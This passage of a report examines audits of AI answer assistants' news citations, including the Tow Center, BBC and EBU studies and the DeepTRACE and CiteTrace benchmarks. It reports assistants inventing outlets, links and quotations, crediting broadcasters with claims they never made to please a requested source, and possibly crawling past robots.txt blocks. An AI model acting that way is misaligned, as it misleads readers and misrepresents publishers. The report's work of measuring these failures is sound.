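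These results show that a deal doesn't guarantee accurate citation, but they don't show that deals make no difference. With only ten excerpts per publisher, a tool that could identify 40 percent of all *Chronicle* articles would still score one or zero out of ten about one time in twenty. AI companies also don't choose their partners at random, and *Time* may have done well because its articles are famous and other sites quote them. A better test would compare results for the same publisher before and after it signed a deal.

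Mark Howard, *Time*'s chief operating officer, told Columbia Journalism Review that the AI companies intended to show partners' content accurately but had not committed to being right 100 percent of the time. A deal may also take time to affect the product, and the Tow Center researchers qualified their finding with "At least not yet."

### What a right answer about a blocked site proves

Publishers use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers not to read certain pages. The file has no legal force of its own and does not stop software from reading a page. Five of the eight tools used crawlers with publicly known names, so Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar could look up which publishers had blocked those crawlers. The researchers expected these tools to answer correctly when they had access and decline when they didn't.

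Whether a publisher allowed a tool's crawler did not reliably determine whether the tool could identify its articles. Perplexity Pro correctly identified nearly a third of 90 excerpts from publishers that had blocked it. The free version of Perplexity identified all ten excerpts from *National Geographic*, which blocked its crawlers, put the articles behind a paywall and had no formal relationship with the company. No publisher blocked Copilot, probably because it shares a crawler with Bing and blocking it would remove the publisher from Bing's search results, yet Copilot declined to answer more often than any other tool. Ten of the 20 publishers allowed Gemini access, but it gave only one fully correct response and declined to identify some excerpts because they seemed political.

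A block in robots.txt does not reliably keep a publisher's work out of AI answers. The test can't show whether Perplexity ignored the blocks, because a tool can get information about a blocked article from a syndicated copy, from another outlet that quotes it, or from its training data if the article is old enough. It might also use another company's search index, as ChatGPT sometimes does with Bing. A search index could be enough, since the tools only had to give a headline, publisher, date and URL. An ordinary search listing can contain all four, so a tool need not have opened the article.

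*National Geographic* is the most suspicious case. One or two correct answers could come from copies, but ten out of ten would require copies or search listings for every article. The paywall is weaker evidence than it seems, because the magazine's site loads the full text and then hides it behind a pop-up, so software that fetches the page gets the article anyway, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025). Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar conclude only that Perplexity "may have disregarded" the magazine's preferences. They also cite 2024 reports by *Wired* and the developer Robb Knight that Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt. Those reports support the accusation better than the excerpts do.

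Wrong answers about sites that appeared to permit crawling are ambiguous for a similar reason. Publishers can also restrict bots through services such as Cloudflare and TollBit, and the researchers couldn't see those restrictions, so some of these sites may have been blocking crawlers.

None of this means that blocking has no effect. The Reuters Institute found that ChatGPT's answers in early 2024 depended heavily on whether a news site had blocked it. And when the Tow Center asked the standard versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity for a subscriber-only *MIT Technology Review* article in October 2025, both responded that they couldn't access it because the magazine had blocked their crawlers. (That is one article, so it can't show that either company always complies.)

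The Tow Center asked every AI company in the March 2025 study for comment, and only OpenAI and Microsoft replied. Neither addressed the specific findings. OpenAI said that ChatGPT helped 400 million weekly users find quality content, that the company had worked with partners on citation accuracy, and that publishers could manage its search crawler through robots.txt. This statement was nearly identical to part of its reply in November. Microsoft said it respects robots.txt. Perplexity, which says that it "respects robots.txt directives", did not respond to questions about *National Geographic*.

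### An unusual task, run once

The main objection to both tests is that few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask which article it came from. OpenAI's word "atypical" is fair. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar concede that the design may not reflect typical behaviour, but reply that ordinary search handles the task easily and that a tool that can't find the source should say so.

The reply works as a defence of the test, since it shows that the information was available and the question had a clear answer. It works less well as a comparison with Google, because the researchers threw out any excerpt that Google couldn't trace, including any that Perplexity could have identified. Google was therefore certain to pass. It also had three chances per excerpt, while the AI tools had to commit to one answer.

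The task may also expose a particular weakness of answer assistants. A traditional search engine can match an exact string of words, but an answer assistant typically rewrites the question first. If it reduces a distinctive paragraph to a few keywords, it loses the wording that identifies the article. Ordinary use is easier because the tool can cite whichever relevant pages the search returns. The 60 percent figure is therefore probably well above the share of ordinary news answers with a bad citation.

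The Tow Center's test was easier than ordinary use in one respect, because the chatbots were asked to name the publisher. Bridgman and Owen found that models with web search named a Canadian news source in only 28 percent of their answers by default. When asked for sources, the models did so in 74 percent (Grok) to 97 percent (Claude) of answers.

The Tow Center ran each query only once, which is a smaller problem, as it was in the Stanford audit. The Tow Center says that a repeat would very likely produce different outputs, but across 200 queries chance moves a tool's average by only about seven percentage points either way, or somewhat more if excerpts from the same publisher tend to succeed or fail together. Variation of that size can't explain the gap between Perplexity and Grok 3, but it limits what anyone can conclude about a single publisher or striking answer.

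### A month of ordinary news requests

Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor at the University of Quebec at Montreal, tested chatbots with a more natural request. Every morning in September 2025, he asked seven of them in French for the day's five most important news events in Québec, with a short summary of each and the URL of at least one article. He describes the experiment in *I used AI chatbots as a source of news for a month*, which the Canadian site J-Source republished from The Conversation. Roy paid for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had Copilot through his employer, and used DeepSeek, Grok and Aria, the Opera browser's assistant, for free.

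Roy recorded 839 responses. Futurism, which gives the raw counts, describes these responses as separate web addresses. Each response is probably one news item with its source, since seven tools supplying five items a day for 30 days would produce at most 1,050 items. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other rows, and it matches the 18 percent that Roy reports.

| Where the source led | Number | Share |
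|---|---|---|
| A news article | 311 | 37% |
| A home page or section page (an "incomplete" address) | 239 | 28% |
| An error page | 140 | 17% |
| A site that isn't a news outlet, or an invented source | 149 | 18% |

Of the 311 items with a working article link, 142 had a summary that matched the article. Another four were accurate only because the tool had plagiarised the text, and just over 45 percent were partially accurate. So about one in six of all 839 items had both a link to an article and a faithful summary. For 528 items, the link didn't lead to a news article, so Roy had nothing to compare the summary with, though some of those summaries were surely right.

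In the worst fabrication, Gemini reported a strike by school bus drivers on September 12 and cited a nonexistent news outlet, examplefictif.ca ("fictitious example"). School transport was disrupted that day, but by a technical problem with electric buses. Grok told Roy that asylum seekers sent to the northern town of Chibougamau had been mistreated and that most had quickly left. It cited a real article in *La Presse*, but the article described the trip as a success, with job offers for 19 of the 22 asylum seekers.

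Most of the partially accurate items had a milder fault. The tool summarised the story correctly but added its own conclusion, for example that an accident north of Québec City had "reignited the debate on road safety in rural areas". The cited article mentioned no debate, and Roy knew of none. He found such conclusions in 111 items. Under the Stanford audit's rules they would be unsupported sentences, and the one about road safety makes a factual claim about Québec politics.

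Roy's results partly support the objection to the Tow Center's test. Across his seven tools, 17 percent of items led to an error page, far below the rates for Grok 3 and Gemini in February. The easier request may not be the only reason, since the products had changed in the meantime. But with ordinary requests, 45 percent of the items still had an address that led to an error page, a home page or a section page instead of an article, even though Roy had explicitly asked for one.

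His experiment also has limits. One person classified everything, the questions covered one region in one language, and the totals combine seven tools that may differ as much as Perplexity and Grok 3 did. He did repeat the question for a month, so the results don't depend on a single day.

### Later tests by the Tow Center

These figures describe products from 2024 and 2025, and AI companies have released new models since. The list of Chandrasekar's articles in Columbia Journalism Review runs to October 2026 and includes no repeat of the excerpt test, so there is no direct way to tell how much the tools have improved at it.

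The Tow Center's most similar later test, in August 2025, used photos. The center gave seven chatbots ten pictures by photojournalists and asked for the location, date and source of each. Only 14 of 280 queries returned the correct location, date and photographer. GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, did best, with just over a quarter correct.

The cause resembles the suspected problem with excerpts. Most of the chatbots described the picture in words and searched for the description, whereas a reverse image search compares the picture with other pictures. Grok picked out the words "Venice Beach" on a shirt in a photograph of floods in Valencia and placed the scene in Venice, Italy. Perplexity Pro traced the same photograph correctly, its only success in ten attempts. Columbia Journalism Review says GPT-5 did better partly because it occasionally seemed to run a real reverse image search.

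Since then the center has published smaller checks of how the tools access news. In October 2025 it tested two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, which can operate web pages for the user. Both retrieved the full text of the *MIT Technology Review* article that the standard chatbots had declined to fetch. This may not work consistently, since MediaPost's *Pushing Past The Paywall* relays a report that another outlet, Gadgets 360, later tried the same thing and was refused. When asked to summarise a *PCMag* article whose owner was suing OpenAI, Atlas drew on tweets, syndicated versions and other outlets' coverage instead of reading the original.

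Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) examines an earlier step, whether a chatbot searches the web at all. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, *Wired* asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT denied that it had happened. The Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the attack, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in between, so the center suspects that ChatGPT had not run a search the first time. One question asked on two occasions can't show how often this failure occurs.

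## The BBC and EBU audits of answers about the news

In December 2024, the BBC tested whether assistants report an article's contents accurately, which the Tow Center's excerpt test had not checked. Its own journalists read whole answers to questions about the news. In mid-2025, the BBC repeated the test with 21 other public broadcasters and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service media with members in 56 countries.

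Both audits count answers, whereas the Stanford audit counted sentences and links. One bad citation can therefore make an answer fail even if its ten other citations are good. An answer can also fail for reasons unrelated to its citations, such as missing context.

### The BBC's test in December 2024

BBC researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC News sources where possible. The BBC published the results in February 2025 as *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants*. It normally blocks the assistants from its site, but it told Nieman Lab that it had changed its robots.txt file to let them in during the test (Owen, 2025). According to *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (Price, 2025), BBC journalists who were experts in each question's topic rated the answers on seven criteria, including accuracy,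 attribution and impartiality.

The journalists found significant issues in 51 percent of the answers and at least minor ones in 91 percent. Tobitt (2025), in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies*, reports significant issues in more than 60 percent of Gemini's answers and just above 40 percent of Perplexity's. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* reports that 19 percent of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors. Gemini, for example, said that Britain's National Health Service recommends that smokers quit by methods other than vaping, but the service does recommend vaping to smokers who want to quit.

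The BBC also reported that 13 percent of the quotations credited to its articles differed from the original or did not appear in the article cited. According to Tobitt, this figure is based on eight bad quotations and 62 answers that quoted the BBC. If some of those answers contained several quotations, the share of bad quotations was lower than 13 percent. Even if 62 is the right denominator, a sample that small is compatible with a true rate of about 7 to 23 percent. None of the eight bad quotations came from ChatGPT.

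In an example from the BBC's own news report, Perplexity cited BBC News when answering a question about the Middle East and described Iran as having shown "restraint" and Israel's actions as "aggressive". Price notes that the BBC article contained no such characterisation. Broadcasters mind such errors because a reader would reasonably conclude that the BBC had taken a side.

### Thirty questions in 14 languages

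The larger study, led by the BBC, involved 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, because a single broadcaster testing assistants in English can't tell whether the problem is general. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) describes the study in full.

The organisers drew up 30 core questions from what audiences had searched for, favouring those that the most participants had reported on. The questions included "Who is the Pope?", "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Four broadcasters (the BBC, Canada's CBC, Germany's DW and NPR in the United States) asked them in English, and the other 18 translated them. Some broadcasters added local questions, which supply many of the study's examples but don't count towards its main percentages.

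Every question followed a template, which the EBU prints as "Use [participating organization news organization] sources where possible. [QUESTION]". NPR's version of one question was "Use NPR sources where possible. Why did the US bomb Yemen?" Staff opened a new chat for each question and collected the answers between May 24 and June 10, 2025. They used the free version of each assistant with its default settings, which meant GPT-4o for ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash for Gemini. Broadcasters that normally block the assistants lifted their blocks for this period.

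The Finnish broadcaster Yle ran the questions in both Finnish and Swedish, so each of the four assistants received 23 sets of 30 questions, for a possible total of 2,760 answers. After the organisers removed refusals, failed attempts and answers that nobody was available to rate, 2,709 remained. The 271 journalists from the participating broadcasters who rated the answers did not know which assistant had written each one. For each criterion they chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know".

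| Criterion | What the journalists judged | Answers with a significant issue |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Whether the sources provided support the claims | 31% |
| Accuracy | Whether the facts are right and direct quotations match the cited source | 20% |
| Context | Whether a non-expert gets enough information and perspective to understand the answer | 14% |
| Opinion and fact | Whether the answer keeps the two apart | 6% |
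| Editorialization | Whether the answer adds opinions that seem to come from the broadcaster | 6% |
| Any of these | | 45% |

A problem is rated "significant" rather than "some" if it has a material effect. For accuracy, that means it "could materially mislead the reader". Including minor issues raises the share of answers with a problem from 45 percent to 81 percent. The editorialization figure covers only the 2,221 answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's content.

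The EBU's publicity overstated the main result. According to the headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), assistants do this "45% of the time". But the 45 percent includes answers whose only serious fault was a missing link or too little context, which don't necessarily misrepresent anyone's journalism. The study's finding that 15 percent of answers referring to the participating broadcaster's content misrepresented it, through a significant inaccuracy or a bad quotation, fits the headline's claim much better.

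### How Gemini moves the averages

Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72 percent of its answers, and every other assistant was below 25 percent, so the overall figure of 31 percent is not typical of any of the four. The next table uses the counts in the study's appendix, and its last row leaves Gemini out. The column for facts excludes quotations, so its total is lower than the published 20 percent for accuracy as a whole.

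| Assistant | Answers | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 31% | 17% | 14% |
| Without Gemini | 2,034 | 34% | 18% | 18% | 14% |

Without Gemini, the share of answers with a significant sourcing issue falls from 31 to 18 percent, and the share with any significant issue falls from 45 to about 34 percent. YouChat had a similar effect on the Stanford averages. The total also weights each assistant equally, so the public would encounter significant issues in 45 percent of answers only if people used all four equally.

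Gemini had the fewest significant issues with accuracy of the four assistants. An assistant can evidently be as accurate as its competitors and still make it very hard for readers to check its answers.

Many of Gemini's sourcing problems were missing links rather than pages that failed to support a claim. Gemini gave no link to any specific page in 42 percent of its answers, each of which counts as a significant sourcing issue in the study. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, Gemini's answer included a statement that such a well-known fact didn't need a link to NOS.

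Missing links don't explain all of Gemini's sourcing issues, however. Subtracting the 42 percent from the 72 leaves 30 percent of its answers, which had at least one link but still had a significant sourcing issue. That is about half of the Gemini answers with links.

The 72 percent figure is also a poor guide to Gemini's performance in English. Among the BBC's own answers, the figure for Gemini was 47 percent, and only one answer from the four assistants lacked a direct link. Across the whole study, assistants were significantly more likely to include links when they answered in English. The EBU suggests this is because English dominates the models' training data, which makes English sources easier for them to find, but it didn't test this explanation.

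### What counted as a sourcing failure

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion guide for developers and newsrooms, lists 38 ways an answer about the news can go wrong. Fourteen concern sourcing, and they range from giving no sources to crediting the wrong outlet for syndicated material, a fault the Tow Center had often found.

Some of the cited links were invented. When CBC asked ChatGPT whether Türkiye is in the EU, the answer linked to a Wikipedia article called "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". There is no such article, and the EU has no official policy of that name, though the title implies one. Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT produced URLs that looked credible but did not work, including some on the broadcasters' own sites. Norway's NRK worried that on polarizing topics, a dead link to its site could make readers think it had quietly removed a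 story.

In a second category, the assistant cites a real page that doesn't support its claim. When the Swiss broadcaster SRF asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, ChatGPT answered that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, and cited an SRF article. The claim may well be true, but the article reported something close to the opposite, that the EU was reluctant to criticise Hungary.

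When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the subject on 1tv.ge, the website of the Georgian public broadcaster GPB. It treated this lack of coverage as a denial and answered that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

Most credits to the wrong outlet came from Gemini. When CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini credited CBC News three times, including for the view that climate change had made the fires much more likely. None of its five links led to CBC, and the first went to NPR. CBC's journalists could not find where the statements came from, beyond interviews with experts. The journalists recorded an incorrect or unverifiable credit of this kind in 54 percent of Gemini's answers, and in no more than 4 percent of any other assistant's.

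The toolkit's sourcing categories also include pages that are unsuitable for the question. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006. Gemini supported a statement about Greenland by linking to an earlier Gemini answer in a shared chat. Perplexity used satirical columns as factual sources for two broadcasters. The Stanford audit would have passed some of these citations, because it checked only whether the page supports the sentence. The EBU's 31 percent therefore covers a wider range of faults than Stanford's figure for citation precision, and the two aren't directly comparable.

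### Altered and invented quotations

The second study gives much better evidence on misquotation than the BBC's eight cases because it includes 1,053 answers with a direct quotation. Of these answers, 12 percent had a significant issue with the wording or the speaker.

| Assistant | Answers with quotations | Significant issue | Any issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 190 | 4% | 27% |
| Perplexity | 311 | 11% | 36% |
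| ChatGPT | 262 | 11% | 35% |
| Gemini | 290 | 20% | 56% |
| All four | 1,053 | 12% | 40% |

The last column, which adds the minor issues from the study's appendix, is arguably the more informative one for quotations, because quotation marks indicate the speaker's exact words. The journalists found at least a small departure from those words in two answers out of five. In 87 of the 128 answers with a significant issue, the problem involved a quotation credited to the broadcaster's own reporting.

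The EBU's 12 percent is not comparable to the BBC's earlier 13 percent, because the BBC counted any altered or missing quotation from its own articles, while the EBU counted only serious problems with quotations from all sources.

Many of the altered quotations look like paraphrases inside quotation marks. The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Under the heading "Key Quotes", the answer quoted Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite union, as objecting to "drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 without any compensation". In the BBC article it cited, her words were "savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 with no mitigation". The figure is correct and the meaning is nearly the same, but the altered wording is less angry. Two other quotations in the answer, one credited to the union and one to Birmingham City Council, did not appear in any of the cited pages,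 and the BBC couldn't find them elsewhere.

Assistants attributed other quotations to the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Volodymyr Zelensky with calling the Ukraine minerals deal "balanced and fair", but the cited article, from the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT, showed that his economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko, had said it.

Broadcasters were especially troubled when an assistant attributed other people's views to the outlet itself. Gemini told Sweden's SVT that "critics, including SVT" argued that Orbán had undermined democratic institutions, but SVT had reported criticism of Orbán by others. Copilot credited Germany's ZDF with an analysis of wildfire risk that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. A check that only compares quotations with the page would miss this kind of error because the words themselves are right. For a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality,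 it may be worse than a misquotation, and BBC audience research from the same month suggests that readers hold the outlet partly responsible for such errors.

### From 51 to 37 percent

The BBC alone took part in both rounds, so a change over time can be measured only for the answers it reviewed. The share of those answers with a significant issue fell from 51 percent in December 2024 to 37 percent in May and June 2025.

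| Significant issues in the BBC's answers | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion and fact | 12% | 3% |

The comparison uses 362 answers from the first round and 237 from the second, including answers to the BBC's local questions. With samples of this size, the 14-point fall is probably too large to be chance, but the six-point fall in accuracy problems could be. Gemini accounts for about five of those six points because its rate dropped from 46 to 25 percent, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve. Gemini's rate of sourcing problems stayed at about 47 percent, while the other three assistants improved, including Copilot, which fell from 27 to 10 percent.

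Two changes in method skew the comparison between the rounds in opposite directions. The BBC used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second. If paid versions are better, the products improved by more than the figures show. But the second round's questions were easier in that fewer of them concerned developing stories, which assistants are known to handle badly, because coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing questions further in advance. The EBU offers the comparison only as a sense of the overall direction.

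The assistants refused to answer 3 percent of questions in the BBC's first round, but only 0.5 percent (17 of 3,113) in the international study. Refusals don't count as errors in either round, so fewer refusals can mean a higher error rate, as with the paid tools in the Tow Center's test.

### Broadcasters as judges

The organisations that rated these answers had an interest in the result, because serious errors help to support their policy demands and litigation. In the study's foreword, the EBU and the BBC call for publishers to have greater control over how assistants use their content, and urge regulators to consider the prominence of public service media in AI answers. CBC/Radio-Canada is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI.

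To make the marking fairer, the study gave journalists written definitions, with examples of the difference between a minor and a significant issue. Project teams at each broadcaster then checked whether every significant issue was supported by clear evidence and correctly classified, and a central team checked again. This should have removed many unfair marks, though the project teams worked for the same broadcasters as the journalists. Hiding the assistants' names also helped. Some journalists may have guessed them from the style of the answers, since Copilot's tended to be short and Perplexity's ended with long lists of links. But each journalist reviewed only about 11 answers on average, so most had little chance to learn the patterns.

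The best reply to the charge of bias is that the most damaging result required almost no judgement. The EBU checked whether answers contained links by searching the text for "http". An invented web address or a quotation missing from the cited page is nearly as easy to confirm. Broadcasters are also better placed than outsiders to catch some errors. For example, SVT's staff know at once that SVT has not denounced Orbán.

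The other results depend much more on judgement. ChatGPT reported that Jordan Bardella, a possible French presidential candidate, lacked "experience", and Spain's RTVE objected that its article had suggested a lack of "preparation". NOS objected to the phrase "positive developments" in an answer on climate change because readers might attribute the value judgement "positive" to NOS. A less strict reader might accept both answers. The EBU presents them as examples of problems but doesn't give their ratings, so it isn't clear whether they count towards the 45 percent.

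The totals depend heavily on where raters set the threshold for an issue. Significant sourcing issues appeared in 31 percent of answers, but the share rises to 56 percent when minor issues are included. Liu and colleagues reported how often their annotators agreed, but this study gives no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer, so we can't directly tell how much the threshold varied between newsrooms.

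The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26 percent at one broadcaster to 67 percent at another. Each broadcaster rated about 120 core answers, and with samples of that size, chance alone would put most of them within nine points of the average. The wider spread suggests that broadcasters judged answers by different standards, or that the assistants' quality varied a lot by country. The EBU accepts that differences in interpretation probably contributed, along with the assistants' command of each language and how each broadcaster's website works. It warns that the study was not designed to compare countries or languages, and that each broadcaster is responsible for the quality of its own data.

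The sample is also smaller than it looks, because all the answers respond to the same 30 questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 48 percent of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers to a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Swapping a few contested questions for simple ones would lower the average noticeably. The selection was still fair, since the organisers did not pick questions to trip the assistants up and say they ignored difficulty.

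### Asking for a particular broadcaster

The most serious weakness in the sourcing results is that each prompt began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's sources, such as Yle's. Few people do this when they ask a question like who the Pope is. The broadcasters had a sensible reason for the instruction, because they needed answers that drew on their journalism to see how assistants treat it. But the instruction may have caused some of the errors that the study counted.

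The EBU suggests that the instruction may explain why Gemini tends to write "according to RTVE and other sources" without linking to RTVE. Gemini may have complied only in its wording. Yle's staff thought Gemini "overly eager to please at the expense of accuracy". If they are right, ordinary questions would produce fewer false credits than the 54 percent in the study.

Other assistants' answers show traces of the same effect. When Yle asked in Swedish who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died the month before, and cited the unrelated Wikipedia article about Yle for part of the answer, most likely because it had searched for the broadcaster's name along with the question. When Belgium's VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages, including the news site's home page, an article about first-class train seats and a 2012 report on a mumps outbreak.

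The EBU points out that the instruction didn't stop assistants from using other sources, and that raters did not mark them down for doing so. Neither point shows how much of the 31 percent the instruction caused, because the study did not ask the same questions without it as a control. The instruction is unlikely to have caused all of it, since Jean-Hugues Roy named no outlet in his requests and still got many items without a link to an article.

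Lifting the blocks probably improved the assistants' results, since in everyday use they may have to rely on copies of a broadcaster's reporting. Testing the free versions may have made the results worse than paying users would get. Google's AI Overviews were left out because in trials they often did not appear for questions about current news.

The products had begun to change by the time the study came out. When the EBU checked the free versions on October 16, 2025, ChatGPT had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, while Gemini still ran on 2.5 Flash. Some of the journalists said that checking a single answer could take several hours, so repeating the study for each new model would be a lot of work.

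## DeepTRACE and CiteTrace: checking each claim against its cited page

Two other audits used software for most of the checking. DeepTRACE (2025) compared a statement with a web page about 80,000 times, and CiteTrace (2026) scored 761,495 citations.

### How software checks a citation

Both audits follow roughly the same steps. A program sends questions to the answer assistants and saves the answers with their links. It splits each answer into statements, usually a sentence or two long, and records which links belong to each statement. It then downloads the linked pages and extracts their text. A model judge receives a statement and the text of one page, and labels whether the page supports the statement. Finally, people label a sample of the same pairs to measure how often the judge agrees with them.

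The main advantage is cost. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) paid its human annotators $25 an hour. At that rate, if a person needed three minutes per comparison, 80,000 comparisons would take 4,000 hours and cost $100,000.

The main disadvantage is that a mistake in any step of the audit can look like a mistake by the answer assistant. If the program attaches a link to the wrong sentence, or saves only the first part of a long page, the judge may correctly find no support in the text it has. The audit then records the citation as unsupported, even though a reader who clicked the link would find support for the claim.

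### Two grids of statements and sources

DeepTRACE compares each statement with every page the answer lists, not only the pages cited for that statement. It stores the results in two matrices, each with a row for every statement and a column for every page. The citation matrix marks which pages the answer cites for a statement, and the factual support matrix marks which pages support it.

The invented example below combines both grids in one table. An assistant answered a question about heat pumps in three sentences and listed three pages. "Cited" alone means that the answer cites the page for that sentence, but the page doesn't support it.

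| Statement | Page A | Page B | Page C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pumps use less energy than gas boilers. | Cited, supports | Supports | Supports |
| They cost more to install. | – | Supports | Cited |
| Most owners recover the extra cost within five years. | Cited | – | – |

Three of DeepTRACE's eight measures follow directly from the grids:

- Citation accuracy = supporting citations ÷ all citations = 1 ÷ 3
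- Citation thoroughness = supporting citations ÷ all pairs where a page supports a statement = 1 ÷ 4
- Unsupported statements = relevant statements that no listed page supports ÷ all relevant statements = 1 ÷ 3

Citation accuracy is close to the Stanford audit's citation precision. The third measure differs from citation recall, which would fail both the second and third sentences. DeepTRACE distinguishes the second sentence, where the assistant found a supporting page (B) but cited the wrong one, from the third, where it had no evidence.

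Two more measures concern the list of sources. One is the share of listed pages that the answer never cites, here page B. The other is the share a reader would need to verify every sentence that has any support. This is also page B, since it supports both such sentences. The remaining three measure how much of the text is relevant to the question, whether it gives only one side of a debate, and whether it does so with great confidence.

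High thoroughness isn't obviously desirable, since the assistant in the example would have to cite all three pages for its simple first sentence. The judge also checks only one page at a time, so a sentence that needs two pages together, like the Stanford audit's sentence about cycling, can be marked unsupported by both. The judge can answer "partial" as well, but the grid records only yes or no, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues don't explain how they convert a partial match.

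### What DeepTRACE found

For the audit, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues put 303 questions to three search tools (Bing Chat, Perplexity and You.com), GPT-5 with web search, and five deep research tools, which search in several rounds and then write a long report. Of the questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public controversies, and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology who had taken part in the team's earlier user study. The results date from August 27, 2025.

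| Tool | Statements per answer | Citation accuracy | Unsupported statements | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 141.6 | 79.1% | 12.5% | 54.7% |
| YouChat deep research | 52.7 | 72.3% | 74.6% | 63.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 36.7 | 62.1% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 30.1 | 58.0% | 97.5% | 63.1% |
| Gemini deep research | 23.9 | 50.3% | 53.6% | 80.1% |
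| GPT-5 web search | 34.9 | 31.4% | 58.9% | 69.7% |

The three search tools that the table leaves out had a citation accuracy of 40 to 68 percent. No tool reached 90 percent, the level the audit treats as acceptable. GPT-5's deep research reports were the most accurate of the nine, but one in five of their citations did not support the statement it was attached to. When the same model was used as an ordinary search tool, fewer than a third of its citations supported their statements.

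The abstract gives a range of 40 to 80 percent for the deep research tools. The lower end seems to come from a sentence that puts Gemini at 40.3 percent, but the results table has 50.3 percent. One of the two is presumably a typo.

The figures for unsupported statements are harder to trust, because some are inconsistent with the rest of the table. Perplexity's deep research answers average 30 statements and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per answer. At 58 percent accuracy, three or four of those citations support their statement. But only 22.5 percent of the statements, about seven per answer, are rated relevant to the question, and 97.5 percent of those are rated unsupported by any listed page. That leaves about one supported relevant statement in every six answers. Averages needn't multiply out exactly, but this gap is about twentyfold. GPT-5's deep research tool also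 scores exactly 87.5 percent on three quite different measures (relevance, necessary sources and thoroughness), which could be a coincidence but looks more like a copying error.

The results on one-sided answers cover only the debate questions. An answer passes if it includes a single opposing statement, yet more than half of GPT-5's deep research reports, which ran to about 140 statements, failed. Ordinary Perplexity gave one-sided answers to over 83 percent of these questions, nearly always in very confident language. The deep research tools were more cautious, with fewer than 20 percent of their answers both one-sided and strongly confident.

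How bad this is depends on what the user wanted. The questions are one-sided, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and someone who asks for reasons may reasonably be given them. A one-sided answer can also have perfect citations. The audit's more worrying example is a pair of questions about bottled water. GPT-5's deep research tool mostly argued for a ban when asked why we should ban it, and against one when asked why we should not. Each report includes links, but someone who read only one wouldn't learn how strong the opposite case looked in the other.

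### CiteTrace's questions and three scores

DeepTRACE checks only whether a cited page supports the statement. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also checked whether the page was the right kind to cite. Their dataset, CiteTrace, starts from 11,200 questions, 400 from each of 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They picked subjects such as medicine, law, personal finance and car maintenance, where good answers need expertise and companies have an interest in shaping them. The models received only the title of each post, which is sometimes not a question ("IRS notice of owing money for income tax and interest").

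Between March 26 and April 9, 2026, Seo and colleagues sent every title to ten models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. This produced 112,000 answers and 1.27 million citations.

CiteTrace queried the models through the companies' APIs, the interfaces other software uses to call a model, with a short prompt that told each model to use its search tool. Consumer apps add their own instructions and may not search, so the results may not match what a user of ChatGPT or Gemini sees. DeepTRACE instead collected its answers from the products' own web pages. Both audits tested GPT-5 with web search, and 69 percent of its citations failed in DeepTRACE compared with 42 percent in CiteTrace. The audits also used different questions and judges, so the gap can't be attributed to the API.

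Each citation in CiteTrace gets three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counts as a failure:

- Alignment is about purpose. A page that exists to sell something is a poor match for a factual question. Only 5.1 percent of citations failed.
- Suitability is about the type of publisher. The failure rate was 27.1 percent.
- Fidelity is about whether the page backs up the text that cites it. The failure rate was 30.6 percent.

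The suitability score comes from a fixed table that combines a page's subject with its publisher. Three of its ten rows show the idea.

| Subject of the page | Official body | Research paper | News | Wiki or forum | Blog or social media | Company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
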